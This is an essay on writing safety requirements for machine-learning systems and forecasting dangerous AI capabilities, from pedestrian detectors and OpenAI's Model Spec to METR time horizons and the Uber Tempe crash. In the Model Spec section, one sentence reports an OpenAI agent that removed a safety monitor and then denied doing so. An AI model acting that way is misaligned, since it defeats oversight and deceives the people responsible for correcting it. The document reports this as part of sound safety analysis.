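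One reply is that the training pictures are the specification. Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues suggest in *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) that engineers could treat data as detailed requirements. Salay and Czarnecki had already rejected a training set as a substitute for a specification. A finite set of pictures cannot cover the infinite number of inputs that a specification can, and it may not be representative. It may include very few situations in which people get hurt, because those are rare. Training also fits the model to the pictures, so success on them is not an independent check.

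Salay and Czarnecki estimated what share of the standard's verification and testing methods would still apply to a trained component, counting the highly recommended ones double. Without a specification, about half of each kind would still apply, even if engineers could understand how the component works. With a specification but a component that engineers can't understand, such as a typical neural network, 97% of the testing methods would still apply but only 26% of the verification methods.

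### Shrinking the part that nobody can specify

Salay and Czarnecki advise keeping machine learning out of safety functions that don't need it. Before training anything, a team should ask whether ordinary code could meet the safety requirement, and if so, write the code. If a component has several requirements, the team can split it and program the parts that have clear rules.

Sometimes the team can replace a vague requirement with a stricter one that is easier to define. The team cannot completely specify "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres", but it can specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres", because engineers can program obstacle detection using radar or laser sensors. A car that stops for every obstacle also stops for every pedestrian. But it may also brake hard for a drifting carrier bag, which is dangerous on a motorway. The stricter requirement also doesn't help when a crash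 is unavoidable and the car must choose which of two obstacles to hit.

For what remains, engineers can write partial specifications, which constrain the answer without fully defining it. One useful kind is an invariant, a change to the input that must not change the output:

F(g(I)) = F(I)

Here I is a camera image, F is the detector and g is the change. If g moves everything in the picture one pixel to the right, the detector must still report the pedestrian. g could also add snow, change the season or dim the light. An invariant for clothing would require the same answer when a person puts on reflective strips. Engineers could have written that invariant without defining a person, but they would first have had to think of clothing. The Honda and Mazda that drove into the dummy with reflective strips would probably have failed a test based on it.

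### From a hazard to a number of pixels

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, give engineers a procedure for writing the parts they can. The group, from the University of York, starts with the hazards of the whole system and works down to the trained component, building a safety case along the way. For a car that might fail to react to people at a crossing, their examples form this chain:

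| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Component | When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, identify pedestrians on or close to it in their correct positions |
| Model: boxes drawn around people | No more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds the whole person |
| Model: performance | Positions within 5 pixels of the true ones; an accuracy of at least 0.93 in identifying whether anyone is in the area |
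| Model: robustness | The same performance in all the lighting the car will meet, and whatever the person's pose |
| Data | Pictures from a camera placed as on the real car, taken at all times of day, in sunlight, under cloud, with headlights on rural roads and under street lamps |
| Test | Check the model on a separate set of pictures that played no part in its development |

A reader can trace the 5-pixel figure back to a person on a crossing, much as an aviation engineer traces a test back to a hazard. But the table does not define "pedestrian". The people who label the pictures decide case by case what counts as one, and the requirement only sets how often the model's output must match their labels.

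Hawkins and colleagues want requirements to address the errors identified in the hazard analysis rather than a general score, because misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph matters less than misreading it as 70 mph.

They also describe a "semantic gap" between what people intend and what the written requirements capture, and think it is very hard to write a complete set of requirements for a system that works in an open environment. Their procedure is therefore iterative. If the model fails the test in some conditions, the team may have to collect better data, retrain the model or reconsider the requirement.

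Data requirements look like the easiest part to write early. The training data for a DeepMind model that detected acute kidney failure came mostly from men (93.6%), although doctors would use the model for women too. Anyone who knew of this intended use could have required a better balance before collecting any data.

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, independently applied the York procedure to SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system they built for a simulated car. They kept its operating conditions minimal, but still had to produce 34 pieces of evidence and a large safety case. They also found that the formula they used to choose between trained models determined essential trade-offs, so the whole team had to agree on it. For example, counting a missed pedestrian as only slightly worse than a needless stop is a decision about safety, even if it never appears in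 a list of requirements.

### Accurate models that break known rules

Even a partial specification can reveal faults in an accurate model. *Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) describes two tasks for which people could state simple requirements before training, yet accurate models broke them.

For driving, researchers trained six advanced video models on 22 road videos, each about eight minutes long. The models drew boxes around things on the road and gave each box some of 41 possible labels. The researchers checked the labels against 243 logical rules about which ones can go together. For instance, a traffic light cannot be red and green at once, and it cannot move. At least 89% of the predictions broke at least one rule, however confident a model had to be before it assigned a label.

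Giunchiglia and colleagues used records from UK Biobank, a large health study, to train models to predict people's risk of developing diabetes within one year, two years and so on up to ten. Someone's risk over ten years cannot be lower than their risk over five. Models built with logistic regression and random forests broke this rule at least once for about 20% of patients, while those built with neural networks and XGBoost broke it for over 99%. Random forests had the fewest violations but the lowest score for predicting five-year risk, so a developer who chose by score alone would have passed over the most consistent model.

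Developers had trained these models for performance without giving them the rules, and the results show that a model can score well without learning requirements that seem obvious to people. Many violations do little harm, and Giunchiglia and colleagues accept that the diabetes example probably has limited direct impact. Researchers can build such rules into a model so that its outputs always satisfy them. Writing the rules first would also have exposed mistakes in the driving data, where some labels described a vehicle as both approaching and moving away.

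### Two models with the same score

Giunchiglia and colleagues also mention a mistake from early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Developers trained models to tell scans of Covid patients from a common set of other chest scans, which came from children. The models learned to tell adults from children. On that data, "has Covid" and "is an adult" give the same answers, so a test on similar data could not show which rule a model had learned.

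*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the general problem that models which do equally well on the test set can behave differently in use. Training usually starts from random numbers, so a developer who runs the same procedure twice gets two different models. Both might find 93% of the people in the test pictures, even though one relies mainly on legs and the other on heads and shoulders. The developer would have no reason to prefer either based on that result, but the model that relies on legs could miss a pedestrian in a long coat.

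The developer can distinguish these two models by adding people in long coats to the test. Other differences will remain wherever neither the data nor the written requirements specify what the model should do.

### Searching for the missing requirements

If engineers cannot list every requirement in advance, they can search for the ones they missed. Bennaceur and colleagues, who apply the relation D, S ⊨ R to learned systems, made this search part of requirements engineering. Their program generates scenes from a grammar that defines which people, surroundings and behaviour it may combine. It runs them in a driving simulator and searches for cases where the car breaks a requirement. Engineers then discard failures in conditions outside the car's intended use and look for patterns in the rest.

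The failures with children occurred because the detector's confidence score was too low to trigger the brakes. The detector also missed children in moderate fog, which the group kept within the intended conditions because drivers can expect it. The group then tried several repairs.

| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| Use a larger detector | Average precision rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but the car still braked too late at short distances |
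| Train on 1,000 more labelled children | Collisions in scenes that had previously failed fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather; successful braking in fog rose from 0% to 100% |
| Retrain briefly on 50 examples of failure | Almost no improvement |
| Brake gently at 30% confidence and fully above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs), without retraining |

Bennaceur and colleagues attribute the larger detector's late braking to the extra 1.6 milliseconds it takes to process each image. But a car at 50 km/h travels only about two centimetres in that time, so something else probably contributed. The samples were also small, with five fog runs for each type of pedestrian in the original tests.

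The group began with the aim of not hitting pedestrians, but much of the detail came from testing. After the failures, they set explicit limits on visibility, thresholds for confidence and response time, and graded promises about braking when the detector is unsure. This combines writing a specification first with building a system and then evaluating it, and it seems to suit a narrow component well. However, the program can only vary what is in the grammar, and the group does not claim that it finds every failure. They also cannot guarantee that the repairs will ever be finished, because fixing one failure can cause another.

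### A model without a fixed job

These methods depend on the component performing one task. People can usually agree whether a picture shows a pedestrian, but they have no comparable label for the right answer when someone asks a chatbot whether to leave their partner.

OpenAI's main attempt to specify such a model is the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, first published in 2024. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains how the company writes it. The Spec's hard rules are mostly prohibitions on conduct such as contributing to catastrophic risks, and neither users nor the developers who build on the model can override them. A larger set of defaults, on matters such as objectivity and tone, applies unless someone asks for something else. A "chain of command" determines which instruction the model follows when instructions conflict. For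 example, the model should generally mock a user who asks it to, but it should refuse to help them make a bomb.

The company argues that a short instruction like "be helpful and safe" would not be enough, no matter how intelligent the model was. Mathematics has objective answers, but people disagree about how to balance helpfulness against safety. Without more detailed rules, people would have no text to debate, and the model would make those decisions.

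In its Model Spec, OpenAI usually describes behaviour that it is aiming for within three months, and it adds rules as new capabilities and products arrive, as it has for autonomous agents. The Spec is therefore little evidence that a developer can describe good behaviour years before a capability exists.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models increasingly take actions with serious consequences, so they need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that care, for instance, includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and doing work that others can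 rely on. A tester would struggle to turn that into a measurable threshold such as "within 5 pixels".

The details that OpenAI retired were mostly about style, so retiring them need not be an admission that detailed rules do not work. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes an earlier version with sections on a warm, empathetic manner and on formatting such as bullet points. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar overall, with the firmest principles unchanged and the chain of command essentially the same. Mowshowitz objected to calling all the deleted material style, because it included encouragement to be kind and to love humanity.

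Some of the guidance on actions became more specific, with a new note against getting round a restriction by delegating the forbidden action. But the duty to control side effects is now a default that users can override. OpenAI still writes down what its models must never do and whose instructions come first, but it now leaves more of what makes a good answer to the model's judgement.

Even the older, more detailed text left much room for disagreement. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 requests that each put two reasonable values in conflict. In one, a user asks for a paragraph telling a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely save 50% on IT costs. Twelve models from four companies gave substantially different kinds of answers to more than 70,000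 of the requests.

Zhang and colleagues then had three AI models read OpenAI's Spec and judge whether answers from five OpenAI models complied. Any two judges agreed about 70% of the time. The three together scored 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A majority of judges found a problem with all five answers for 9.7% of the requests on which the OpenAI models differed most, compared with 0.7% of those on which they differed least. When the researchers examined such cases, they found principles that contradicted each other or allowed several interpretations.

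The requests were designed to be hard, and people might agree more often than the AI judges did. But if a requirement counts as written only when a developer and an outsider would agree on whether it was met, parts of the Spec did not qualify in these cases. The rewrite may not help much. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance on difficult cases.

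### As the job becomes broader

The broader a system's job, the less of its behaviour people can write down as a relation between inputs and correct outputs. They can specify nearly all of an obstacle sensor's behaviour. For a pedestrian detector, they can specify a useful part and rely on labelled pictures for the rest. They can also restrict the detector's operational design domain, the conditions in which the car may use it. Mattioli and colleagues explain that without such limits, a convincing test could require millions of samples. The developer of a general-purpose model has neither agreed labels for most of the model's answers nor a fixed list of its uses.

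A company that builds a product on the model can narrow the model's job again. If a bank's assistant answers only questions about accounts, the bank can write down correct answers to many of those questions. Engineers can also limit what the model can do, as with the gateway in the database move. A product with limited uses can therefore have a much fuller specification than the model it runs on.

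Prohibitions are the requirements best suited to a system that does many kinds of task, because a rule such as "do not help anyone make a nerve agent" applies to all of them. The rule is harder to apply than to write, because the model has to recognise whether answering a chemistry question would help someone make a nerve agent. People cannot give it a complete rule for this, just as they cannot give it one for recognising a pedestrian.

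Language models do have one advantage over the detector in that developers can instruct them in words. An engineer has to supply pictures to make a detector treat a person in a wheelchair as a pedestrian, whereas a language model can apply a sentence saying so. More capable models may also need fewer instructions. OpenAI used to instruct its models to show their working before answering a difficult calculation, but newer models learn to do this in training.

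But a model that can explain a rule may still break it. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations, the problem D'Amour and colleagues described. It also says that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) says that a week before rewriting the Spec, the company reported that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

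## Whether dangerous capabilities can be foreseen

People could write a rule against helping anyone make a nerve agent because nerve agents existed before computers. When the danger comes from a model's new abilities, whoever writes a requirement may have to foresee the kind of capability, its level and its date. For the speaking model, the kind is copying a person's voice, the level is how often the copies fool a bank clerk, and the date is when a model will first do it that often.

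People can correctly foresee a capability but badly misjudge when it will arrive. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd (2026) writes in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

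### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

Developers can forecast one property of a future language model fairly well, which is its average error in predicting text. If the model gave probability p to the piece of text that actually came next, its error on that piece is −log p. The loss is the average of these errors over a large collection of text. It falls along a smooth curve as developers use more compute, roughly like this:

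L ≈ a · C⁻ᵇ

L is the loss, C is the compute, and a and b are constants that developers estimate from small models. If b is 0.05, for example, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 11%, whatever the starting point.

The loss curve is smooth because it averages over billions of predictions, so any single ability barely affects it. A model that learns to add three-digit numbers improves only on the few passages that contain sums. A developer who can predict the loss of next year's model to two decimal places therefore still doesn't know whether that model will be able to add.

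In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Deep Ganguli and colleagues argued that the predictable side of this combination encourages companies to build larger models quickly, while the unpredictable side makes it hard to anticipate the effects of releasing them. In the same year, Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples of what they called emergent abilities, which larger models have and smaller ones lack. On some arithmetic tasks, for instance, models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size, and then scores rose sharply. Anyone extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted almost no ability in the larger ones.

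Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. Most of the examples used measures that give no credit for a partly correct answer, so a model that got three digits of a four-digit sum right scored zero. When they gave the same models partial credit, scores rose smoothly with model size.

### Thirty steps in a row

Suppose a task takes 30 steps, a model has the same chance p of getting each one right, and a single mistake ruins the result. The model then succeeds with probability p³⁰.

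| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing 30 steps | Length of task it completes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 4% | About 7 steps |
| 0.95 | 21% | About 14 steps |
| 0.99 | 74% | About 69 steps |

A model can therefore go from nearly always failing to usually succeeding when its accuracy at each step rises by only nine percentage points. The last column shows that halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task the model can complete.

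A sudden rise in a pass-or-fail score doesn't require a sudden change in the model. Testers can get earlier warning by measuring each step of a task separately, since a model with 90% accuracy per step can still have a reassuringly low score of 4% on the whole task.

The calculation doesn't prove that every ability develops this way, because accuracy at a single step could itself jump. Someone also has to think of the task before anyone can measure its steps. Real steps affect each other too. An agent may notice a mistake and correct it, or may misread its instructions and get everything after that wrong. And even if accuracy at each step improves gradually, the harm to victims can jump, because thieves who get 29 of 30 steps right may steal nothing.

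Still, chaining steps seems to be a common weakness. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that agents often struggle more with long sequences of actions than with the skills needed for each one. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, is a more recent example. The British government's AI Security Institute tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average.

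If every step were equally hard, a 30% chance of finishing would imply about 96% accuracy per step and an average of about 18 completed steps. That is close to the real result for only ten attempts. The average number of steps could have shown that earlier models were getting closer while their rate of complete attacks was still zero. But the networks were small and weakly defended, and nobody was trying to stop the intruder, so the result is weaker evidence about attacks on well-defended companies.

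### Forecasts from earlier models and small samples

Researchers have tried to predict how strong an ability will be in future models from models that already exist. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six methods by checking how well each would have predicted the scores of 38 past models. For future agents, they predicted a model's Elo rating from its release date, then its benchmark score from that rating. A chatbot's Elo rating summarises people's choices between its answers and those of other chatbots.

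Pimpale and colleagues forecast that at the start of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, according to the research group Epoch AI, so the forecast was about six points too high. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that it might be too low, because it ignored gains from letting models calculate for longer before answering. They forecast only 54% for general agents whose builders made little effort to bring out the model's ability. Anyone writing a requirement in advance therefore has to predict that effort as well as the model's ability.

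*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a different method, which predicts how often a finished model will do something rare, such as help with dangerous chemistry or try to gain power. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that each query will produce the behaviour, whereas an ordinary test only counts failures. These probabilities differ between queries even if the model never fails in the test. The highest of them rises predictably as the researchers add queries, and they extrapolate that pattern to larger numbers of queries.

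In one study, forecasts of a model's behaviour could work for up to 1,000 times as many queries as the researchers had tested. A developer with 10,000 test queries might therefore forecast behaviour over ten million, though a popular chatbot may receive billions. The developer must also specify which behaviour to forecast and use test queries that resemble real ones. The method can help a developer set the threshold in a requirement shortly before release, but it can't predict what a model that doesn't exist yet will do.

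### The trend in task length

The best-known forecasts of AI ability use METR's time horizon. METR estimates how long each task in a set of software tasks takes a human expert, runs a model on all of them, and fits a curve:

P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the model has a 50% chance of success. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model runs. It is much shorter when higher reliability is required. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of just over one hour.

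The horizon of the best models doubled about every 196 days between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its task set and estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about 5.3 hours. A company predicting when models will reach 100 hours would get very different dates depending on which period it used.

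| Trend the forecaster extends | Doubling time | Time from 5.3 to 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 27 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 18 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 12 months |

All three forecasts fit the published figures, but the company would have more than twice as long to prepare under the first as under the last.

On January 14, 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had to choose between these trends and predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) raises the guess for the end of the year to over 100 hours, close to the fastest row of the table.

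The level of the time horizon is uncertain too. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The main reason, according to METR (2026), is the choice of tasks, which often changes a result by a factor of two in either direction. Few of the tasks are long. Of the 31 that take eight hours or more, people had completed only five under timed conditions, and METR estimated how long the others take. Better performance on short tasks can also lower the estimate. When a METR researcher changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, because the curve could drop more steeply at the long end without the occasional failure on an easy task.

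*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. If every horizon is wrong by the same factor, the slope of the trend stays the same. At a doubling time of 131 days, a factor of 2.3 shifts the predicted date of reaching a given horizon by about five months.

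A steady doubling of AI time horizons may not mean steady improvement, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who saw models progress quickly from three-minute to 30-minute tasks could overestimate how quickly they will reach five-hour tasks.

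### Forecasts that were too slow

A forecast is easiest to judge when it was written down before the result. Around the start of 2025, a group of 421 people, most of them fairly new to AI work, predicted benchmark scores for the end of that year in a survey that Epoch AI later analysed. Four of the benchmarks used percentage scores.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
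|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

These are good forecasts for a year ahead, but the largest error was an underestimate of hacking, the ability with the clearest potential for harm. Some respondents hadn't extended the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores.

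The writer Benjamin Todd made a less accurate forecast for FrontierMath, over a longer period. In August 2025, he predicted that the best model would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd was more optimistic about AI than most of the other forecasters on the same panel.

Todd gives two reasons. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd had also misread low scores. If a score doubles at regular intervals, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, though it may look trivial. Someone writing a safety requirement is likely to make this second mistake, because the requirement should be written while the score is still low.

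Todd concludes that the general public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

### A seven-month jump

A forecaster can choose the right trend and still miss a model that departs from it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compares each model with the straight line that scores had followed since early 2025. The version of Mythos Preview that outside organisations received was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

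Seven months is slightly longer than the six months of preparation that Anthropic's old sixfold safety margin would have provided at the average pace. If a company had scheduled its safeguards for the date the trend predicted, they would have been late.

The index mostly measures whether a model can exploit a known flaw in software. An attacker also has to find flaws, and the evidence on how well models do this is mixed. Twenty-one large organisations reported 262% more serious flaws in May 2026 than the 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use for this work, so the organisations might have found many of the same flaws with older models and an equal budget. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already examined, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. A requirement that mentions only "cyber capability" would not distinguish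 between finding flaws and exploiting them.

It is also hard to tell at first whether a jump is a single exceptional model or the start of a faster trend. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol appeared later in 2026, Epoch AI found that it too was far above the earlier trend line. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* reports that the British government had shortened its estimate of the doubling time for cyber abilities from eight months to four. Someone planning around the old estimate would have expected four doublings to take 32 months, but at the new rate they would take 16.

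### Forecasts that were too fast

Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. The survey respondents and Pimpale and colleagues all overestimated SWE-bench scores. Events have moved at 70–90% of the speed predicted in AI 2027, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress. Todd found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

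The writer Ramez Naam argues that forecasts based on benchmarks are much less accurate for real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), one extrapolation gives the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on September 1, 2026. That is 133 times the horizon of about 12 minutes that Naam derives from OpenAI's data on its own researchers' use of AI. The gap is smaller when Naam compares the same models on both measures, at 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

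Some of the gap may come from the 80% standard, an objection Naam discusses. If more than a fifth of real tasks were impossible for anybody, no agent could reach 80% on them, however short they were. But METR also says its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

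OpenAI's figures also vary widely between types of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that its agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks that involve running finished models (inference).

Naam's comparison matters most for harms that involve long, messy projects, such as making and releasing a biological weapon. It is less reassuring about breaking into a poorly defended computer, because that task resembles a benchmark in that the attacker either gets in or doesn't, and can easily try again.

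Companies can also influence whether their own forecasts come true. In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announces that the company met the goal on time. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But the definition gives no success rate, so it might cover anything from an agent that finishes one such task in five to one that finishes nearly all of them.

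### Kinds of danger that people named early

The survey also provides some evidence about which kinds of capability people can foresee. Respondents estimated the chance that OpenAI's rating would rise during 2025 in each of the four risk categories in its 2023 framework.

| Category | Possible rise | Median probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Rose |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Rose |
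| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Rose |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |

OpenAI raised its ratings for three dangers, all of which it had named at least a year earlier. The respondents were least prepared for the rise in weapons risk. A model could reach the "high" level either by helping an expert develop a new type of threat or by giving much better help to someone with basic training. Many respondents argued that new threats would be too difficult for models, but they underestimated the help models could give to people with basic training.

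People may have named these dangers early because humans can already hack computers and make weapons. Karnofsky likewise described future models by comparing them with human experts. Comparisons with humans are less likely to reveal dangers that depend on many copies of a model working together, or on a tool that nobody has connected to a model yet.

A survey like this can't measure how many kinds of danger its authors missed, because respondents can only answer the questions they receive. Its success with the listed categories is therefore weak evidence that the list was complete.

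### How each error damages a requirement

Failing to foresee a kind of capability does the most damage. If nobody at the speaking-model company thinks of voice copying, the requirement won't describe it or include staged calls to test for it, and the company will have no reason to build the block. The company can still forbid the harm, theft from bank accounts, and promise to withdraw any product that thieves use for it, but that promise would take effect only after a theft.

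A mistake about the level mainly makes the test less reliable. Suppose a convincing call takes 30 correct steps. At 90% accuracy per step, the model would succeed in about two of the fifty staged calls, below the limit of five. At 95%, the next version would succeed in about 11. The model could go from below the limit to more than twice the limit in one release, and a safeguard designed for occasional fraud might not be enough. Adding a limit on accuracy per step would give the company earlier warning. If the staged calls are much easier than real ones, the company instead holds back a model that could not have fooled a bank.

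If a forecast gets the date of an ability wrong, the requirement doesn't need rewording unless it contains a date, but the safeguard may not be ready in time. If the block takes a year to build and the ability arrives seven months early, the company has to withhold the voice feature for seven months while its competitors sell theirs, which gives it a reason to break its promise. If the ability arrives late, the company has spent money on the block too soon, but its customers are no less safe.

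## Cases in which new capabilities fell outside the written requirements

The writer of a requirement can misjudge the kind of capability, its level or when it will arrive. They can also get all three right but leave out the setting where the harm occurs, for example by covering customers' use of a model but not its behaviour in the developer's own tests. Real failures tend to combine these errors. The four cases below involve a test car, a draft law, a group of AI agents and a model that its developer withheld from the public. The car differs from the other cases because it lacked an ability it needed, rather than gaining a new one, but it is included because investigators reconstructed almost second by second how this gap in its design led to a death.

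### A pedestrian away from a crosswalk

In 2018, Uber was testing self-driving cars on an 18-kilometre loop through Tempe, Arizona. Uber let the cars drive themselves only on roads it had mapped, at up to 45 mph (72 km/h), and not in heavy rain or snow. A person sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. On the night of March 18, one car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road over 100 metres from the nearest crosswalk.

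The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software first classified Herzberg as a vehicle, then switched several times between "vehicle", "unknown object" and "bicycle". Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of the object's past movement, so it kept predicting that Herzberg would stay still or travel along the neighbouring lane.

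The software also assigned pedestrians a likely goal only near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could use a person's movement to predict that they would cross the road, but only if it kept recognising them as a pedestrian, and it never recognised Herzberg as one. The missing goal is therefore only part of the explanation, and the discarded records probably mattered at least as much.

When the car was 74 metres away, it could have stopped in about 42 metres within the software's own braking limits. But the software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back the brakes for one second. Uber had designed this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause needless violent manoeuvres. The driver was supposed to react during that second, but had been looking down at a phone streaming a television show. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one less than five months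 earlier, according to Fortune (2019).

The car's systems reported no fault during the trip. ISO 26262, the car industry's main safety standard, deals with hazards caused by malfunctions, so it barely applies to a crash like this. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. An early version appeared in January 2019, ten months after Herzberg's death. Engineers using the standard look for "functional insufficiencies", which are gaps in a specification or limits in performance, and for the conditions that turn them into hazards. In Tempe, the discarded records were one insufficiency, and a person wheeling a bicycle across the road was the condition that exposed it.

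The standard sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. Engineers redesign the system to handle the known hazardous situations, and they test it in varied conditions to find unknown ones until they can argue that few remain. The standard gives them no way to know when they have found them all.

Of the five parts of a requirement, the harm was always clear. The capability was incomplete because nobody had made sure the software could follow a person whose label kept changing. The safeguard also failed because it relied on one bored person staying alert. But according to Fortune, Uber's test unit had no formal safety plan, so the crash provides little evidence about how well a careful specification would have worked.

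Uber later changed the software to keep its records of an object when the object's label changes, and to brake hard even when braking can only soften a crash. It also put a second person back in the car and began to monitor the crew's attention in real time. The company told investigators that the new software would have started braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before the impact. The NTSB asked the federal road safety agency to require safety reports from companies that test such cars, and asked Arizona to have experts review a company's plans before granting a permit.

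### A law based on intended purpose

Under the European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act, a company's duties depended mainly on its system's intended purpose, meaning the use the company described in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The draft listed high-risk purposes, such as selecting job applicants, scoring borrowers and marking exams. A company selling software for one of these purposes would have had to manage the software's risks, document how it worked and let people oversee it, while the seller of a spam filter would have had almost no duties.

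This approach suits a product with one job, but a general-purpose model has no single intended purpose. Its developer could truthfully describe it as a program for producing text. If a smaller company used the model to build a tool for ranking job applicants, it would take on the duties for a high-risk system, even though it had not trained the model and could not easily inspect it. If a member of the public asked the model for help with a weapon, no listed purpose would apply.

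OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while European governments and the European Parliament were still negotiating the EU's AI Act. Millions of people were soon using ChatGPT for homework, computer code and medical questions. The draft law attached duties to specific uses, so it did not cover an ability that came without a stated use. It also lacked tests and safeguards for such an ability, because those depended on the same list of uses.

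The final Act, adopted in 2024, kept the list of high-risk purposes and added separate rules for general-purpose models, which it defines as models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Under these rules, which have applied since August 2025, developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

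The EU AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Legislators could set this threshold without knowing what such a model would be able to do, and developers can estimate before training how many calculations a model will need. But as training methods improve, a dangerous model may need fewer calculations and fall below the threshold. The Commission can change the threshold, and it can also designate a model below it as having systemic risk on other grounds.

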